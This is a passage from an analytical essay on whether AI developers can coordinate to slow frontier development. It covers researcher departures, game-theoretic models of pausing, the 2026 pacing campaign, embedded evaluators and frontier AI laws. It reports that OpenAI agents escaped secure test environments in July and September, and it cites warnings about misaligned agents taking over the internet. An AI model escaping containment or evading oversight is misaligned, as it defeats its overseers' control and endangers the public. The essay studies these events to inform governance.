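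If a penalty for lagging now dominates in the real labor market, the last companies to adopt a practice should lose more researchers as their rivals adopt it, or have to pay more for equally good ones. A company that drops the practice should also lose employees who cite that as their reason for leaving.

### Where researchers go

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, produced the best-known figures on researchers' movements. According to Fortune (2025), the firm found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

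These numbers fit Amodei's account, but also several others. SignalFire expected some of the movement because Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. If the ratios count moves, they also depend on company size, because a company with four times as many engineers as another would lose four to it for each one it gained, even if every engineer was equally likely to switch. DeepMind also kept almost as large a share of its recruits as Anthropic did. The people in the retention figures joined before Anthropic published its first safety framework, so the framework can't have attracted them, though the company's general reputation for caution may have.

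Pay could be more revealing than movement, because if researchers accept less money to work under a strict policy, the difference shows roughly what the policy is worth to them. TechRepublic reported that Amodei was unwilling to match the salaries Meta was offering in 2025, and most of his staff evidently stayed. But much of their pay is in stock, and by August 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a public listing at about $2 trillion, so staying may have been more lucrative as well as more principled.

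The prominent job moves of 2026 don't consistently favor more cautious companies. In June, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and its shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the news. Lilian Weng left the startup she had co-founded, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI and work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), such people look for money, equity before a stock market listing, computing power, and influence over what gets built. Ideological differences also matter, but they are one motive among many.

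Restraint can also drive researchers away. Shazeer had left Google once before, frustrated that it was so slow to turn an early chatbot into a product. The net effect of caution on recruiting therefore depends on both the researchers a developer gains and those it loses to faster rivals.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training, and four months later Jumper chose the company. This is a partial test of whether the promise helped recruiting. Either it had not been attracting many people, or Anthropic looked more careful than the alternatives even without it.

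### Resigning over safety

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. These departures are close to what Amodei describes, since a rival gained skilled people who said publicly why they had moved. OpenAI set up a safety committee on its board that May but did not noticeably slow its releases.

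By 2026 people were leaving Anthropic with warnings too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February. He did not say exactly why, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN (2026) described his resignation as part of a wave of departures from the industry, which included an OpenAI researcher who feared that the technology could manipulate its users.

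Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much larger audience. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon had worked at OpenAI since 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his warning and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

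Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Within a week, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that this came after the resignation, but that doesn't show Coxon caused it. The day before Coxon quit, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave as his first reason that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also points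 to the Hugging Face break-in and to evidence that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. Coxon probably made it easier for executives to say in public what several of them were already considering. His resignation did not stop the work he had warned about. On August 28, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and it told reporters so the day his posts spread.

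Coxon also did not leave for a stricter employer. When Leike moved, OpenAI lost a researcher to a rival, which gave it a competitive reason to care. When a researcher leaves the industry because even the most cautious developer seems too reckless, no rival benefits. The employer loses about as much however many other companies are careful, and the people most likely to object next time have left. People in this position appear in Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of New York magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They knew the dangers when they joined, but lost trust in the companies' leaders, who listened to objections and promised changes that never came. Some former employees have since gone into independent auditing or public campaigning.

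### Equity, sorting and contracts

Employees who worry about the race also own stock in the companies taking part in it. Someone with 0.01% of a company worth $2 trillion has $200 million, and would lose $20 million if a slowdown reduced the company's value by a tenth. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the executives called for restraint. Equity can also affect when people speak. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their stock vests (becomes theirs to keep), and Coxon left after four. Mills observes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

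Once their stock vests, though, employees can more easily afford to dissent. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, and Curi reports that some of the researchers who clash with their executives are among the best paid in the field. Anthropic is also giving employees a vote on certain limited matters through a class of shares created in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that employees and founders together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees with a lot of stock might use that power to protect a restraint norm or to get rid of one.

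Employee pressure could also weaken if researchers sort themselves among developers by their views. If every researcher who cares about X has already moved to Anthropic, the other developers no longer risk resignations by refusing to adopt it, though adopting it could still win some of those researchers back. The flow of engineers from OpenAI to Anthropic and Coxon's comparison of the two staffs both suggest some sorting.

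However, the sorting is far from complete. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political donations put them on the same side as Anthropic rather than their own president. Staff at several rival companies also signed the July 2026 statement in favor of pacing. The concentration of cautious researchers at Anthropic limits what management can do, and Curi reports that these researchers complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But employees who believe their company is the most responsible one also have a reason to want it to win.

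Contracts can keep departing staff from explaining why they left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticize it, and told them they could otherwise lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI stopped using them and released most former employees from them. The former employees in Huxiu's account describe the same exchange of silence for vested equity. Noncompete clauses, which Fortune listed in 2025 among the ways AI companies hold on to researchers, are void in California but can be enforceable in Britain, where DeepMind is based. They delay the moves that would penalize a lagging employer. These restrictions don't apply to the candidates in Amodei's story, who never worked for the companies they turned down and are free to explain their decision.

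OpenAI fired three employees on October 1, 2026, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if that was the real reason, and not dissent, the firings may have made colleagues more careful about what they share with outsiders.

Researchers may also lose their bargaining power. Some told Axios they fear that AI will automate enough of their work to make them less valuable, which is one reason to take a large offer now. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals without it. If the plan works, employees will have the least influence when many of them most want development to slow down.

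### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the best-documented concession when he cancelled, in September 2026, the second half of the $50 million he had promised to a political group that fights AI regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to show how staff had pressed him. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026) attributed his retreat to fear that talented people would leave for Anthropic, which would make it a clear example of a penalty for lagging. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives across the industry have to prioritize safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

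But the decision saved Brockman $25 million, and OpenAI lost no sales or time because of it. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers, and it has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. This support could become expensive if the resulting laws are strict. OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to public hostility and trying to shape rules they considered inevitable. Ending the agreements that silenced former staff was another small sacrifice, and Anthropic's influence on it is doubtful because the immediate cause was bad publicity.

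Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Even real sacrifices by Anthropic would not be evidence that recruiting caused them. Amodei's claim about recruiting is about how Anthropic's rivals behave, and there is no public case of a rival giving up substantial revenue or speed because candidates had turned it down.

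In the closest example, Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested in 2018, and lost real business by doing so. The staff changed what Google did for some years, but other companies still had as much to gain from acting differently.

A larger sacrifice would be hard to justify on recruiting grounds alone. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Losing a tenth of that to a delay would cost about $1.7 billion, enough to pay 1,700 researchers an extra $1 million each. Money would not have kept Coxon, but a developer that wants to avoid slowing down only has to keep enough of his colleagues.

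## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier development

Researchers who stay at a developer can also ask for the whole race to slow down, as campaigners had done for years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

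Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which relied on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or the law.

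A developer loses less by reporting a danger under such a scheme, because its rivals have to stop as well. Getting the rivals to stop is the hard part, since the danger is in another developer's model and they could use the time to pull ahead.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models could not yet deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, R, the payoff in the two-developer game when both hold back, is higher than it was in 2023. Restraint becomes stable once R is larger than T, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival. But the benefit of getting ahead has grown too, so T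 may have risen just as much.

### What Anthropic and the employees said

In June 2026 Anthropic published a post about AI systems that improve themselves, saying it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the post as a call for a global pause, but Anthropic's own slowdown depended on what others did. Coordination games and social dilemmas differ in what a developer would want to do once its rivals were holding back, and Anthropic's statement addressed that situation. However, "would expect to" is not a promise, and Anthropic had withdrawn a firmer commitment in February.

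In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They called on Washington to back joint work with other countries on ways to control how fast automated AI research moves. They wanted the option of slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so.

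The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If so, a developer loses by holding back while all its rivals race, which is consistent with both a stag hunt and a social dilemma.

John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If developers are in a coordination game, the statement could help them the way the poll helped the societies in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

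### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
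2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although his company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

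The three endorsements look like a small cascade because each man was responding to Amodei's essay, but Altman may have used the essay as a good moment to say publicly what he already thought. Siddiqui (2026) reported the day before, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs at a recent staff meeting.

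It is also unclear what the executives agreed to. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and wants outsiders to confirm this, but he does not want to halt training or technical progress. Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet shown that they meant the same thing by "slow" or by oversight. Until they agree on a speed, each company can describe its current plans as pacing, and none can accuse another of breaking the agreement.

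That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know this was "another bid for regulatory capture" (companies shaping regulation in their own interest) or "an election-season psyop".

Sacks's dare is a poor test of any one company's sincerity, because a developer that prefers joint restraint still loses by slowing down alone. But he addressed two companies, so it is fair to ask why they did not slow down together. Amodei's explanation is that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

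Sacks and others in Silicon Valley also argued that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China seemed to be having the same kind of doubts. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese ones. Slowing more sharply uses up the lead sooner without gaining any more time for safety work. If American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half the speed of their Chinese rivals, the lead lasts twelve months. They make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain six months for safety work. If they stop completely, they still gain six months, but the lead lasts only six months.

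That limit would loosen if Chinese developers slowed down too, and there were some signs of concern in China that autumn. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human control. The White House had taken steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. However, neither country could use a hotline to check how fast the other was developing AI.

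### Why endorsements prove little

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it does not bind the speaker and making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that cheap talk may not be enough to secure joint restraint in a stag hunt, even though both sides prefer joint restraint and need only reassurance.

In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, while the other gets 8. This is a stag hunt, because 9 is better than 8. Changing the 8 to 10 makes it a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what one developer would get in each game.

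| Game and developer's own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Gain if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, holding back | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Stag hunt, racing | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, holding back | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, racing | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The developer gains from its rival's restraint in every row. If announcing that it intends to hold back makes its rival more likely to hold back, the developer will make the announcement in either game, whatever it actually plans to do. A rival that understands this learns nothing from the announcement.

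In Aumann's stag hunt, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 87.5% likely to do the same. If it starts at 50%, its rival's endorsement of pacing should not change that estimate when honest and dishonest rivals are equally likely to give one.

Talk is more informative when a player who plans to defect has nothing to gain by lying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the stag hunt, a hunter who goes for hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever his partner does, so he has no reason to persuade his partner to hunt stag. AI developers are more like the players in Aumann's example, because a company that keeps racing can take customers from one that slows down. A company that has fallen behind may gain the most if the leaders slow down.

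People are often more trusting than Aumann's argument implies. The economist Gary Charness tested the argument in 2000 and found that messages helped players of such games cooperate, though less so when the senders had chosen their move before writing. The executives who endorsed pacing may therefore have made cooperation somewhat more likely. But companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they are more like the senders who had already chosen.

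### What would be more convincing

Actions that require sacrifice are usually more convincing than words. If 90% of honest developers and 10% of dishonest ones would take a certain step, seeing a rival take it should raise a developer's confidence that the rival is honest from 50% to 90%, which is enough to justify cooperating in Aumann's stag hunt. If 30% of dishonest developers would take it, confidence rises only to 75%, which is not enough.

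The game determines how many dishonest developers would take the step. Suppose the step lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5 but persuades the rival to hold back, and that without it both developers race and get 7. In the stag hunt, a developer that takes the step gets 7.5 if it then holds back and 6.5 if it races. Only a developer that plans to hold back would take the step, so it is convincing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that takes the step and then races gets 8.5, so a deceiver has even more reason to take it than an honest developer does. Increasing the 1.5 deduction does not help, because deceiving the rival is worth 3 and cooperating with it is worth only 2.

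A developer's sacrifice convinces a rival only if the rival already believes the game is a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a first step has to hurt a developer that cheats more than it hurts one that keeps its word. Embedded evaluators could do this. If they immediately reveal that a developer is racing, its rival races too, and the cheater's payoff is 7 instead of 10. Each developer gets 9 if both hold back, so cheating no longer benefits either one. The same mechanism lets firms pace together in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

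Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and compares them with the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had called for similar measures across the industry. That makes this the campaign's most informative promise. Still, evaluators at Anthropic help its rivals check on Anthropic without helping it check on them. They can support a slowdown only if rivals hear about a breach in time to respond.

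Developers would also need a common measure of progress, so that everyone could recognize a breach. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and suggests perplexity as one way to measure progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted summary of the post, reports that OpenAI also decided to publish how its own scores had changed over time.

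Publishing these scores gives rivals useful information only if the company measures them honestly and soon enough. Perplexity also misses some kinds of progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while racing in other ways. OpenAI would use the measure alongside other tests.

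The proposal would require a developer to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going past each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, because a threshold becomes a limit once somebody sets it. But OpenAI left the first threshold blank and did not specify what evidence would be enough to pass it, so no developer could violate the rule yet.

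### What the companies did by December

OpenAI made the largest public sacrifices. After its models broke out of a test environment in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

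Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept working on products for customers and on other kinds of research during the pause. Altman said on social media that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company did not plan to pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers.

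The second pause, which covered both training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, began on September 20 and lasted 11 days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that agents had again escaped a secure test environment that weekend, despite the improvements OpenAI had made over the summer. On October 23 the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after cutting frontier training off from the internet (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes using the company's strongest models to attack the new defenses and look for ways out.

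Anthropic acted later but for longer. By December it had delayed its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a new model, by at least six weeks and had restricted early internal use of new models. The restriction matters because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and rivals cannot see this happening.

These concessions are real, but small compared with what Amodei says is needed. He hopes for an extra year or two, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about a fifth of the time from the start of August to the end of November, and each covered only part of its work. A late start may also delay a company less than it seems to. For example, if a 24-week run starts six weeks late, but the wait lets the company use 25% more chips, the run takes about 19 weeks and finishes only a little over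 a week late.

Meanwhile the companies kept introducing new models. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, about a month after warning that the model's cyber capabilities might be critical. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic both introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and paused the general release of new advanced models. In the middle of that month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

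The two companies that had slowed down for safety still had the two highest-ranked models. Perhaps slowing down sets a developer back less than it fears, but the pauses may also have been too short to affect the rankings, or too recent to have affected them yet. A model released in November was probably far along in development before the September pause, and Altman had warned that the August pause would affect later releases.

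### Other reasons to slow down

Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary delay. Google, Meta and xAI also had delays in 2026 but did not attribute them to safety. Someone who counted every late model as restraint would conclude that the industry was slowing down together, when some companies may have had technical trouble. Outsiders could also mistake a real safety pause for technical trouble. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, 刘 (2026) quotes readers who wondered whether safety would become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

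The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that its security had failed. A company may gain from stopping for two weeks to repair the failure even if all its rivals keep racing. Altman gave a broader reason in August. According to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, he said that no single event had been decisive, but that a series of research findings had shown various degrees of misalignment. OpenAI was also moving many researchers and much of its computing power to alignment and monitoring. This supports the safety explanation, because a company merely covering up a bad training run would have less reason to do it.

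A pause may also help a company keep its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI and quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and that more researchers would leave without a pause.

Computing power was also scarce. By September 11, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was so high. If the company could use its training chips to serve customers, pausing training was less of a loss than it would have been when demand was lower. That may have made the September pause easier to accept, but it does not explain why the pause began on the weekend of an escape.

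OpenAI's finances could also explain its decision not to go public in 2026. Altman announced the decision on September 12, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. An offering that autumn might have gone badly, so the decision may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appears. For a company preparing to sell shares, publicity about safety can both reassure investors about disasters and worry them about growth, so it is hard to say whether a planned offering encourages or discourages such publicity.

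Politics may also help explain the executives' campaign. They spoke 52 days before the midterm elections, when some members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session and act on AI. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. He described Senator Bernie Sanders' campaign to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI as the more extreme alternative. If the election had been the only motive, the executives' campaign should have faded after November 3, but OpenAI published its proposal for limits at the end of that month. A wish to influence regulation would have continued after the election, since the laws were still to be written.

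That wish is not evidence of bad faith, however. In a social dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down should ask for a law, because its own restraint would not be enough, but so would a company that wants to burden smaller competitors. The two might propose different rules about who has to comply and who decides whether a safeguard is good enough. Amodei's November essay calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI has argued for an international body able to slow AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to obey such rules themselves, but each could also try to get its existing practices adopted as the standard.

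### Did any company pause because a rival had?

Restraint can become self-reinforcing only if one company's pause makes another company more willing to pause. Events in August were a fairly clean test of this. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the company's critical level and that it was slowing the model's development. Under coordinated pausing, other developers would then have paused related work. A week later, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced a wider pause on August 18, and Axios reported the next day that the two companies were publicly diverging.

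Anthropic's decision to carry on was consistent with what it had said in June. It had said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, and one company had paused part of its work without outside verification. Anthropic may also have been right that its own safeguards were better. Still, a pause by its closest rival was not enough to make it pause at the time. What it would have done if all its rivals had paused is unknown.

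OpenAI's September pause came eight days after the endorsements, but the escape that weekend explains the pause better, since it accounts for both the date and the work that OpenAI stopped. The end of the pause also supports this explanation. OpenAI tied its return to training to stronger security, whereas a company that held back only because others did would watch its rivals to decide when to start again. OpenAI acted like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model that slows down unprompted when the danger is high enough, although the model concerns a lasting change of speed and OpenAI stopped for days.

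Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run is the step most likely to have been a response to a rival. It came after both of OpenAI's pauses and after three rival executives had endorsed pacing, so Anthropic had more reason than in August to think that others might hold back. But in November Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward the laws he wanted, not as an answer to OpenAI. He had also argued in September that every frontier developer should act as though OpenAI's incident had happened to it. On that account, Anthropic was responding to evidence of danger that came from a rival, and it might have done the same if OpenAI had reported the incident and kept training.

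## Laws, a signed accord and antitrust

The main American laws on frontier AI require companies to publish safety policies, report serious incidents and, in one state, hire auditors, but they do not require developers to slow down. Developers that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the law, as a suit filed against four of them in September 2026 alleges.

Law can change d(k), the net gain from restraint, in three ways. As in the original example with five developers, a large enough fine makes restraint the better choice whatever the others do, and a smaller one creates a tipping point. Law can also make agreement risky. With a fine of 3.5 in that example, a developer whose four rivals all hold back gains 2.5 by joining them. If the five agreed to hold back and each expects to pay 3 in antitrust damages for taking part, the developer instead loses 0.5 by joining. A developer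 that slows down on its own doesn't face this risk, so antitrust law discourages conditional commitments the most.

### What the laws made compulsory

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

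New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

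The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Makers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign the code must still comply with the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

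| Law | Voluntary practice it made compulsory | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing a framework, plus faster incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publishing a framework, plus outside audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Testing for serious risks and reducing them | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

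The companies responded to these laws differently. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the European code or a federal agreement instead, and technology trade groups opposed the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke well of the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, though they preferred a federal law. But the political group to which OpenAI's president had promised $50 million campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the act. OpenAI later supported transparency legislation in Illinois. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the EU's AI Act.

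The European code comes closest to requiring restraint. Its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They write their own criteria, so a company that wants to avoid delay can choose lenient ones, although regulators can question its reasoning. In all four places, companies still decide for themselves how fast to train new models and whether to wait for rivals' safeguards to catch up.

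### Are the fines large enough?

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. At its third-quarter 2026 rate of about $16.8 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in that much every eight minutes. OpenAI needed about 20 minutes in the second quarter. If a delay would lose Anthropic a tenth of a quarter's revenue, or about $1.7 billion, the fine is less than a thousandth of what the company would save by breaking a promise to delay. Fines for several violations would still be far smaller than those savings.

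However, small fines may be enough to get developers to publish their frameworks. Publishing is a small burden, and a developer that refused would now be breaking the law as well as looking secretive. In the earlier example, where publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 1, any fine above 1 makes publishing the better choice whatever the others do.

Europe's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of annual revenue. At the same rate, Anthropic would earn about $67 billion over a full year, so the maximum would be about $2 billion. That is more than the $1.7 billion it would lose by delaying, but it still gains by not waiting unless it puts the chance of the maximum fine above 83%. Regulators rarely impose maximum fines, and they would first have to show that Anthropic had broken a rule whose details it had largely written itself.

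SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less in the frameworks that the state can enforce. A company that breaks its framework risks a fine, but one that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. A careful company might remove a promise it expects to keep, in case circumstances change. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It gave other reasons and keeps a separate compliance document, so SB 53 may have had nothing to do with that decision.

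### Did voluntary adoption help the laws pass?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead required practices that several developers already followed, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. New York's legislature likewise passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but the governor obtained amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text closer to SB 53.

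Companies' voluntary adoption of frameworks probably helped these laws pass. A company that already publishes a framework loses little from a law requiring one, and may welcome it because the law binds rivals that have not published. Legislators can also cite existing frameworks to show that the requirement is practical. But SB 53 demanded much less than SB 1047, so it might have passed even if fewer companies had published. Governments had also asked for the frameworks in the first place, at the summits in Britain and Seoul. The Illinois audit requirement suggests that a law can go beyond common practice, since annual independent audits were not yet routine when the governor signed the law.

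If laws mostly make existing practices mandatory, then what companies do voluntarily today matters more, because it can later become law. Publication went from one company's policy to a legal requirement in about two years. No similar shift has begun for slowing down, because few developers have done it for long and none in a form that a legislature could easily copy.

### The White House accord

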